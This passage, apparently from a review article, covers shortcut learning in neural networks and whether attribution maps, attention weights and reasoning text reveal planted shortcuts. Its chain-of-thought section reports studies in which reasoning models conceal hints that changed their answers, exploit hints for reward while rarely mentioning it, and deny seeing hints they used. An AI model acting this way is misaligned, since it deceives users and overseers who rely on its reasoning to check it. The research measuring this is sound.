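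Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined it formally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features have different strengths and training couples them slightly. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its parameters.

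One illustration of the effect used points in two interlocking crescents. An ordinary network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the crescents were moved just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them, the network used only one coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

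Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights:

$$\sum_i \ln\big(1 + e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i f(x_i)^2$$

This discourages the network from becoming very confident on the basis of one feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on coloured digits, where the link between colour and label reversed in the test data. Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The network had still learned the colour, and scored only 9.4% when colour was the only cue. But it was less confident about colour than the ordinary network was, so the digit's shape could outweigh it. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2% without group labels in training. These gains depended on careful tuning, and for the coloured digits the researchers tuned the method on the test environment.

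Pezeshki and colleagues add that starvation can be useful. If the dominant feature remains reliable, ignoring weaker ones can protect the network from overfitting.

### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested whether shortcuts would still appear in very easy tasks. In these tasks, the core feature predicted the label perfectly with only a linear boundary, while the spurious feature was sometimes wrong. Linear classifiers still used the spurious feature.

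The first reason is called a geometric skew. When a straight boundary can separate the training data, gradient descent gradually approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Suppose larger values of the core feature favour the right label. The lowest core value is 0.5 among the many ordinary examples and 2 among the few exceptions. The background adds +1 for ordinary examples and −1 for exceptions.

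| | Core weight | Background weight | Length of weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights using the core only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Smallest weights using both | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

Both classifiers get every training example right, but the second has smaller weights. If a new example has a core value of 0.5 and the wrong background, the second classifier gets it wrong, because its margin is $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.6 = -0.2$.

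The example assumes that the hardest exception is easier than the hardest ordinary example, which is plausible because a small group is less likely to include very hard cases. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to fit handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs grew with the number of examples, though they did not prove why. They did prove that the background weight is at least $1 - 2\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the length of the core weights needed to fit the exceptions divided by the length needed to fit everything. If $r$ is 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6.

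A statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time. If the core value is exactly 1 for every example, the max-margin classifier ignores the background. But early training increases the background weight in proportion to $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of examples in which the background agrees with the label, and later training must correct this with much smaller gradients. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio of the background's influence to the core feature's falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. For $p = 0.95$ and the exponential loss they analysed, the ratio is about 0.24 at $t = 1{,}000$ and still 0.11 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$.

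They also isolated the statistical skew in neural networks. They made two copies of every training picture, one with a spurious cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication changes how often the cue matches the label but adds no new points, so it leaves the geometry unchanged. Networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the cue for both digits and CIFAR-10.

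### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can also memorise the exceptions without learning the core feature. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, varied the size of models while giving each group equal total weight in the loss. They used neural networks for CelebA and linear classifiers on random combinations of a network's features for Waterbirds.

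| Worst-group error | Best small model, training | Best small model, test | Models with zero training error, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 12.4% | 25.6% | Over 60% for the largest |
| Waterbirds | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Larger models nevertheless had lower average error.

Sagawa and colleagues propose that large models tend towards solutions that require less memorisation. In one of their simulations, the spurious feature matched the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples, so a model that used it had to memorise about 300 exceptions. The core feature was so noisy that even the best rule using it alone would misclassify about 16% of examples, leaving roughly 480 to memorise. When the groups were equal in size, the spurious rule would have left 1,500 exceptions, and larger models no longer did worse on the worst group.

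In a simplified linear model, worst-group error can provably be at least two thirds with enough parameters but below a quarter with few. Giving more weight to the exceptions to the shortcut does not help the large model, because once it can fit every example, training leads to the same max-margin classifier whatever the weights are.

Discarding data worked better. Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, leaving 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small model, trained on all the data, had an average error of 11.3%.

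### Predictive features and available features

The spurious feature in that simulation was less noisy than the core feature. Hermann and colleagues instead separated a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They made a feature more available by increasing its scale and less available by passing it through extra layers of random nonlinear functions.

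In one series of experiments, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was made more available by giving it 64 times the scale. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and this bias grew with depth. Linear models were almost unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a clear bias. The researchers also proved, using some approximations, that availability causes this bias in very wide two-layer networks with ReLU units but not in linear networks.

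A similar effect appeared in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. A ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less predictive. This may help explain why image classifiers rely on backgrounds, which often cover more of a photograph than the object does.

Nagarajan and colleagues and Sagawa and colleagues both found shortcuts in linear models, so the bias of nonlinear networks cannot be the whole explanation. The shortcuts in those models came from the scarcity of exceptions and the weight norm needed to fit them. Hermann and colleagues varied a separate cause, how easily a model could extract a feature.

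### A shortcut that suppresses XOR

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analysed how a shortcut develops over a full training run. Each example has $d$ inputs, all either +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two inputs, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. The third input is the shortcut. It matches the label in a share $1 - \lambda$ of examples, the majority group, and contradicts it in the remaining share $\lambda$, the minority group. All other inputs are random.

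The first two inputs together determine the label perfectly, but neither helps predict it alone. The average of label times input is 0 for each of them and $1 - 2\lambda$ for the third, so early training favours the third input for the same reason it favoured the simple feature in Shah and colleagues' data.

The model is a two-layer ReLU network, and training adjusts both layers. Every step uses a new batch of examples, so memorisation can't explain the result. Training goes through three phases:

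1. **Alignment.** Each neuron has a weight on the third input and an output weight, which start with random signs. The two signs quickly come to agree.
2. **Rapid growth.** The weight on the third input grows exponentially. The XOR component also grows, but it gets a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. By the end of this phase, the network's answer matches the third input on almost every example.
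3. **Suppression.** This phase takes up most of the training. The majority examples now have large margins, so their gradients are small. The weight on the third input grows more slowly, and the XOR component hardly grows at all.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as $d$ increases, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group. This happens even with about as much training data as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut.

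The proof requires the minority share to shrink faster than $1/\log d$. It therefore does not cover a fixed share of exceptions, such as the 5% in Waterbirds. Only the suppression phase needs this condition. During that phase, the weight $w$ on the third input changes at each step by approximately

$$\eta\, w \left(1 - \lambda - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma}}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the typical margin on majority examples. Growth stops when $\gamma = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, the same balance point as in the example of animals and backgrounds. If $\lambda$ stays constant as $d$ grows, training can reach this point while the minority examples still provide a useful signal.

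For an idealised single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the XOR component then grows at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$:

| Minority share | Margin at which the shortcut stops growing | Growth rate of the XOR component |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 |

XOR eventually overtakes the shortcut in every row, but it grows about 20 times more slowly at 0.1% than at 5%. LaBonte and Muthukumar also simulated networks with 100 inputs. When the minority share was large enough, some neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, and the networks eventually classified both groups correctly, though other neurons kept using the third input. They call this evidence preliminary because they have no proof for a whole network with a constant minority share.

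### What the theorem implies for the remedies

Just Train Twice assumes that a network's errors early in training identify the pictures on which the shortcut fails. The XOR analysis supports this if training stops at the right time. If it stops before the rapid-growth phase ends, the errors may have little to do with the shortcut. If it stops too late and the minority share is constant, the network may have learned XOR and no longer misclassify the minority.

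Last-layer retraining depends on the network having already learned the core feature. With a constant share of exceptions, the simulated networks had separate neurons for XOR, and a new last layer could give these more weight. Under the conditions of the theorem, the XOR component hardly grows beyond its random starting value, so a new last layer would have little XOR signal to reweight. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that, without pretraining, a new last layer worked well for pictures of vehicles only if the training data contained some exceptions.

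### Shortcuts without the logistic loss

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found a preference for shortcuts under squared-error loss too, which does not have the logistic loss's shrinking weights. They used the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how a training step on one example changes the output for another. In a very wide network, the kernel splits the error into independent components, and component $i$ shrinks in proportion to

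$$e^{-\eta \kappa_i t}$$

where $\kappa_i$ is its eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, the slower component still has about 63% of its error when the faster one is down to 1%. For linear networks on clustered data, Lim and colleagues proved that larger clusters tend to produce larger eigenvalues. Cows on grass form a larger cluster than cows on sand, so the network learns the features of the larger cluster sooner.

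The difference can remain after training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the weight on the direction of cluster $k$ is, apart from its sign,

$$\frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Take one cluster with 45% of the data and another with 5%. With a variance of 0.5, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09. With a variance of 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. Scatter within the clusters therefore makes the imbalance matter much more.

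Lim and colleagues also show that the shortcut can dominate even when training controls the margin, for example through spectral decoupling. They conclude that the tendency towards max-margin classifiers is not the only major cause. In experiments with a ResNet-18 on photographs, the shortcut labels were less predictive than the true ones but aligned more closely with the components that networks learn fastest.

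### Shortcuts across the layers of a network

These theories mostly concern linear or two-layer models, so they reveal little about where a shortcut forms in a deep network. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) investigated this by training some layers on data with a shortcut and others on clean data. Suppose a network's error rate is 10% after clean training and 40% after training with a shortcut. If its early layers come from the shortcut-trained network and its later layers train on clean data, the error rate might be 22%. The early layers would then account for 12 of the 30 added percentage points, because they failed to preserve core features that the later layers needed. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this forgetting. To measure the encoding of spurious features, they reversed the arrangement and trained the later layers on shortcut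 data.

In tests of four architectures on Waterbirds, CelebA and CIFAR-10 images watermarked with a digit, no single block of layers accounted for the whole effect. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding spurious features, and the deeper layers mostly by forgetting core ones. The pattern varied so much between datasets and architectures that the researchers doubt there is a general rule about which layers to retrain. A new last layer can't restore any part of the core feature that the deeper layers have lost, although the results on Waterbirds show that enough of the feature often remains.

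### Data or optimiser

The theories disagree most directly about randomness in training. Li and colleagues describe training as a game in which each example reinforces either a core or a shortcut subnetwork. In this model, computing each step from all the data favours the shortcut in the long run, while using small random batches favours the core feature. Consistent with this, smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour in their experiments with pairs of coloured digits. Adding noise to the pictures increased it.

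LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that training in batches leads to the shortcut, which seems to contradict this, but their proof applies only to batches large enough to leave little randomness and to a limited training time. Li and colleagues also assume that the two subnetworks already exist, while the XOR analysis shows that the core subnetwork may fail to form.

One way to separate the causes is to check whether the best possible predictor on the training distribution would use the spurious feature. If it would, the data are enough to explain some of the reliance, and a better optimiser would not remove that part. This applies to imperfect core features and to part of Lim and colleagues' result, because their formula describes the best linear fit to the data.

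Shah and colleagues' experiment with the 95% feature is the clearest case of a shortcut that the data did not cause. The best predictor would have used the banded features, and the networks were able to learn them, so their reliance on the 95% feature must have come from the training procedure and the network's design. In Nagarajan and colleagues' experiment with duplicated pictures, both the data and the training contributed. The data made the cue frequent, but its frequency mattered because training stopped long before the early push towards the cue had faded.

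Balancing the data doesn't remove every effect of the optimiser. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a preference for simple solutions can harm some groups even when the groups are the same size and there is no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for the model than others. For real photographs, nobody knows the best possible predictor, so researchers can't yet calculate how much of a network's reliance on shortcuts comes from the data and how much comes from the optimiser.

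## Whether explanations reveal shortcuts nobody suspected, 2019 to 2026

Nobody knows everything that a network trained on real photographs relies on. Researchers who plant a shortcut in the training data know at least one thing the network has learned, and can test whether an explanation reveals the shortcut to someone who wasn't told about it. The husky study, which planted snow as the cue, was an early test of this kind, but it had no sound classifier for comparison.

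Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, put every bird in a training set against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without any animal, so it had learned the backgrounds. For each of 15 attribution methods, they built a reference map from the method's map of the empty background and compared it with the map of the full picture. The scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 on the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, so the attribution maps reflected the planted background.

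People made less use of the maps than these scores might suggest. In the same study, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each classifier for sale. The median ratings were:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
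|---|---|---|---|
| Sound classifier | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Classifier that used the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Classifier trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the maps for the background classifier highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected the classifier with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong. They may not see such errors with a classifier that uses a shortcut, because its predictions are right whenever the shortcut works.

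### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Two years later, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well explanations work when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they linked one class to a planted signal: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

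To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the network had not assigned to the linked class and measured the share that switched to that class. They called this share the spurious score. It was above 0.85 for the networks they treated as relying on a shortcut and below 0.1 for every signal in the clean networks.

They then gave both kinds of network pictures with the tag and compared the attribution maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag:

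| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Hands, shortcut network | Hands, clean network | Dogs, shortcut network | Dogs, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps for the clean networks were false alarms, because those networks did not use the tag. On the dog pictures, the scores for the two kinds of network barely differed, and the gradient maps resembled the tag slightly more when the network was clean. Some of this similarity may come from areas that are dark in both maps, which the index counts as agreement. A tag also has sharp edges, and in the earlier sanity checks, some methods traced edges regardless of what the network had learned.

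A network's reliance on the blurred background was harder to detect. None of the four methods reliably indicated it, even when the researchers knew about it.

An auditor may also have only pictures without the shortcut signal, such as a tag, so the maps cannot highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from shortcut and clean networks on such pictures and concluded that the maps gave no dependable warning. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from the two kinds of network, but argues that some may detect unknown spurious correlations. In practice, an auditor usually has no clean network for comparison.

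Adebayo and colleagues tested two other types of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a network's output responds to a concept that the user defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes with few false alarms, but only when someone thought to test for them. Influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on a prediction, brought up more tagged training pictures for a tagged test picture. However, a common quality check tests whether the top-ranked training pictures belong to the same class as the test picture. Because all the tagged pictures had the same label, the shortcut could improve the result and make a defective network look more trustworthy.

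The study also included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. The median recommendations, on the same scale from 1 to 5, were:

| | Not told: sound model | Not told: shortcut model | Told: sound model | Told: shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
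| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about the signals and used TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Among those who had not been told, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so the explanations seem to have raised some doubt. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who got that rating would probably not withdraw the model.

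### Planted words

Text allows a cleaner test, because a shortcut can be a single word and a method either ranks that word first or doesn't. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, invented two tokens, #0 and #1, and added examples to three collections of film reviews and online comments in which the tokens determined the label. They used three rules:

- **Single token.** #0 means one label and #1 the other.
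- **Token in context.** The same rule holds, but only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The researchers trained two kinds of model, BERT and an LSTM, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. On test texts where only the planted tokens predicted the label, every model trained on data containing those tokens scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The planted tokens must therefore have driven the first group's predictions.

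The score for each attribution method is the share of its top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. The method gets one guess for the single token and two for the other rules. These are the results for short film reviews:

| | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT: gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
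| BERT: integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| BERT: LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LSTM: length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM: gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LSTM: integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LSTM: LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was close to the worst for the LSTM. A method that succeeded on the simplest rule could still do poorly on the others. For example, on long reviews with the LSTM, gradient times input found the token every time under the single-token rule, but scored 0.35 under the token-in-context rule.

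Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. A gradient has one component for each of the hundreds of numbers that represent a word, and the user has to combine these components into a single value. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the components instead of taking the gradient's length, BERT's score for the single token fell from 0.99 to about 0.4. They think this explains why another team, which also averaged them, found single-token shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time.

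This is good evidence that attribution can find a planted word in a text that contains it. Highlighting words is less suitable for shortcuts that depend on relations between words. With the word-overlap rule, for example, a map might highlight any of the shared words without revealing the rule.

### A limit on what attributions can tell

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that choosing a method for two popular mathematical properties does not guarantee correct answers to some important questions. The first property is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. The second is linearity, which means that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both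 properties.

A model with one feature shows the problem. Let the feature be the brightness of a watermark, which is 1 in the picture and 0 in the baseline. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | If the watermark becomes slightly brighter | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | Output rises | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | Output stays the same | 1 |
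| C | 0 | 1 | Output falls | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | Output rises | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | Output stays the same | 0 |

A reader can't tell from an attribution of 1 whether a slight change to the watermark would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. They can't tell from an attribution of 0 either, because models D and E both have that attribution but only D's output changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen at any input, and with many features. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, some model has both. Consider a test that uses only the attributions to decide whether a model is sensitive to a feature. Let its sensitivity be the lowest probability with which it flags a sensitive model, and its specificity the lowest probability with which it clears an insensitive one. Then

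$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A test that flags every sensitive model with at least 80% probability must also flag some insensitive model with at least 80% probability. Flagging models at random 80% of the time, without using the attributions, would do equally well.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black baseline usually does. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this, but linear models can't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

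The attributions in the table correctly show the effect of changing the watermark from 1 to 0. That effect is closer to reliance than the effect of a slight change. With several features, however, this interpretation of the attributions can fail, as it did for the maximum of two nearly equal numbers.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether a theorem about the worst possible model matters for networks that people actually train. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output responded. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

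The image result has limited relevance to shortcuts because each feature was a single pixel, while a hospital tag covers many. Earlier experiments had also given good reason to distrust the scores of individual pixels. The result for tables is harder to dismiss because their columns are the features users want to know about.

Asking the model directly avoids the theorem. To test for sensitivity to one feature, a user can try $n$ random values near the current one and flag the model if the output ever changes by more than $\epsilon$. This never flags an insensitive model. If the output can't change faster than $L$ times the feature and the values cover a range of size $\delta$, the test detects a sensitive model with a probability of at least

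$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, five queries are enough for 92%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels of a watermark would need about 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%. But an auditor who already suspects the watermark can erase all of it at once, using one query per picture.

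### The dispute over attention weights

Some language models have attention layers, whose weights seem to explain the model's output. An attention layer gives each position in a text a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so many researchers displayed them as a heatmap of the words that mattered. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether these weights explained the predictions of LSTM-based models on tasks such as judging film reviews.

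They first compared the attention weights with gradients. The average rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the task and the predicted label, and between 0.48 and 0.84 in simpler models that process each word separately. The difference makes sense because an LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words into each position, so a high weight on a position doesn't mean that the word itself mattered.

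Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for very different attention weights that gave almost the same prediction. In one negative review, the model had put most of its attention on "waste". With most of the attention on "was" instead, its output was still 0.01, where 0 means certainly negative. They argued that the two words can't both be the reason. Their search resembles the attack of Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, but changed the attention weights instead of the input.

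In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that an output may have more than one valid explanation, so finding another does not disprove the first. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

Their experiments partly support both sides. When they forced the model to weight all positions equally, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on one news task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention can't explain much about a model that hardly needs it. On other tasks it did carry information. They gave the trained weights to a simpler network that saw each word without its context, and compared the results with those for alternative weights from a model trained to produce different attention:

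| F1 score of the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the alternative weights were much less useful than the original ones. Trained attention therefore often indicates which words are informative for the task, but an auditor needs to know which words the model relied on, and that is a stronger claim. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance. They concluded from experiments with people that attention still can't serve as an explanation that improves trust and reliance.

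### Reasoning text as an explanation

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a heatmap, a chain of thought could name a cue that nobody had suspected. Researchers test this by planting a hint in the question and checking whether it changes the answer and whether the reasoning mentions it. The hint has the same role as the tag on an X-ray.

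In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention hints that sway their answers, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. One hint was to put the right answer in the same position in every worked example before the question. This swayed the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention it. Chen and colleagues extended the method to reasoning models in 2025, with six kinds of hint. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

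In March 2026, Young tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each question came without a hint and with six different hints towards the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged its dependence on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference.

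Young also classified the cases with a keyword search, followed by a vote of three other models on the unclear ones. The two methods disagreed about which hints the models conceal most:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
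| The question's metadata contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. A model can mention the professor and then present its agreement as the result of its own analysis. The keyword search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge that checks whether the reasoning depended on the hint may not count it.

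These choices make it hard to say whether models now disclose their use of hints more often. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria were different and the model may have changed. Some switches may also have happened by chance, in which case there was nothing to disclose.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the answers may also omit the hint because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

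Comparable figures for the strongest current models are scarce. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that, as of November, no leading developer published a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include such tests in its safety framework reports. Several of these companies also show users only a summary of the model's reasoning, which leaves outsiders less to examine.

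*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts cases worse than leaving out the hint, in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question although their answers demonstrably used one.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They tested three small models, whose reasoning left out at least 80% of the hints that changed their answers. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases, so the reasoning was affecting the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

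They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. For hints from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the hint was close to 90% in one model, though it stayed below 50% in the other two. They take the increase with more samples as a sign of incompleteness. But if each text had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent texts would reach the same level:

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

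A user who reads one text would still miss the hint most of the time. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra samples hardly helped.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving a hint out of the stated reasoning doesn't prove that the reasoning played no part. But this makes little practical difference to someone looking for an unknown shortcut, because the text still doesn't mention the shortcut.

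### Automated searches

Other methods look for patterns across many inputs instead of explaining one prediction. Domino, for example, collects the pictures that a classifier gets wrong, groups similar ones and describes each group in words. It can find a group such as "cows on a beach" without anyone naming the background first. But it needs correct labels to identify the errors, and it can't find a shortcut that never causes an error in the test data.

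Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, developed a search that needs no labels. Their method, published in October 2026, examines models that rank pictures by how well they match a text:

1. A captioning model describes every picture in a collection, such as photographs of faces.
2. A language model extracts objects, settings and other attributes from the captions, and a clustering program merges terms with the same meaning.
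3. The model under examination ranks the pictures for a query such as "person".
4. The program compares how often each attribute appears among the top-ranked pictures and in the whole collection. It repeats the comparison on 1,000 random resamples and reports differences that are unlikely to be chance.

When the query was "good", the model AIMv2 ranked smiling faces too highly. For "person", the share of pictures described as showing an Asian woman was 18.7 percentage points higher among AIMv2's top results than in the whole collection. Parent and colleagues repeated the search on another set of faces to check whether such associations came from the models rather than from one collection. They could compare 15 associations across several models, and 14 had the same direction in the second set, though some were much weaker.

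Mistakes by the captioning model need not ruin the comparison. Suppose it mentions 60% of real smiles and wrongly reports a smile in 10% of other pictures. If smiles rise from 30% of the whole collection to 50% of the top results, the captions show a rise from 25% to 35%. The difference is half as large but has the right direction. In general,

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\, \Delta_{\text{true}}$$

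on average, where $\alpha$ is the rate of correct mentions and $\beta$ the rate of false ones. The proof assumes that both rates are the same for the top results as for the rest. If the captioning model noticed 80% of the smiles in the top results because those photographs were clearer, the captions would show a rise from 25% to 31% even if smiles were equally common in both. Two other captioning models gave similar results, which makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it.

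The search can only find what a caption mentions, so it would probably miss a slight blur or traces of JPEG compression. It also establishes only a correlation. For example, smiling faces may rank highly because they tend to be well lit and facing the camera.

Some methods search for shortcuts by changing the input and observing the output, so they directly test what causes a prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues describe several, including one that learns which region to blur in order to change the prediction and one that tries many random masks. These methods seem more accurate than integrated gradients and SHAP on many tasks, but nobody has proved mathematically when they are reliable. A blurred or masked region can also distort the output simply because it looks unlike the training pictures.

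### From a bright region to an established shortcut

The best argument for attribution is that it reduces the number of things to test. A gradient map takes one backward pass, while a blind search over ten pixels can take thousands of queries. Attribution can also point to cues that a caption would leave out, as when SpRAy led researchers to the padding around aeroplanes. In the tests with planted words, ranking words by gradient length put BERT's shortcut at the top almost every time.

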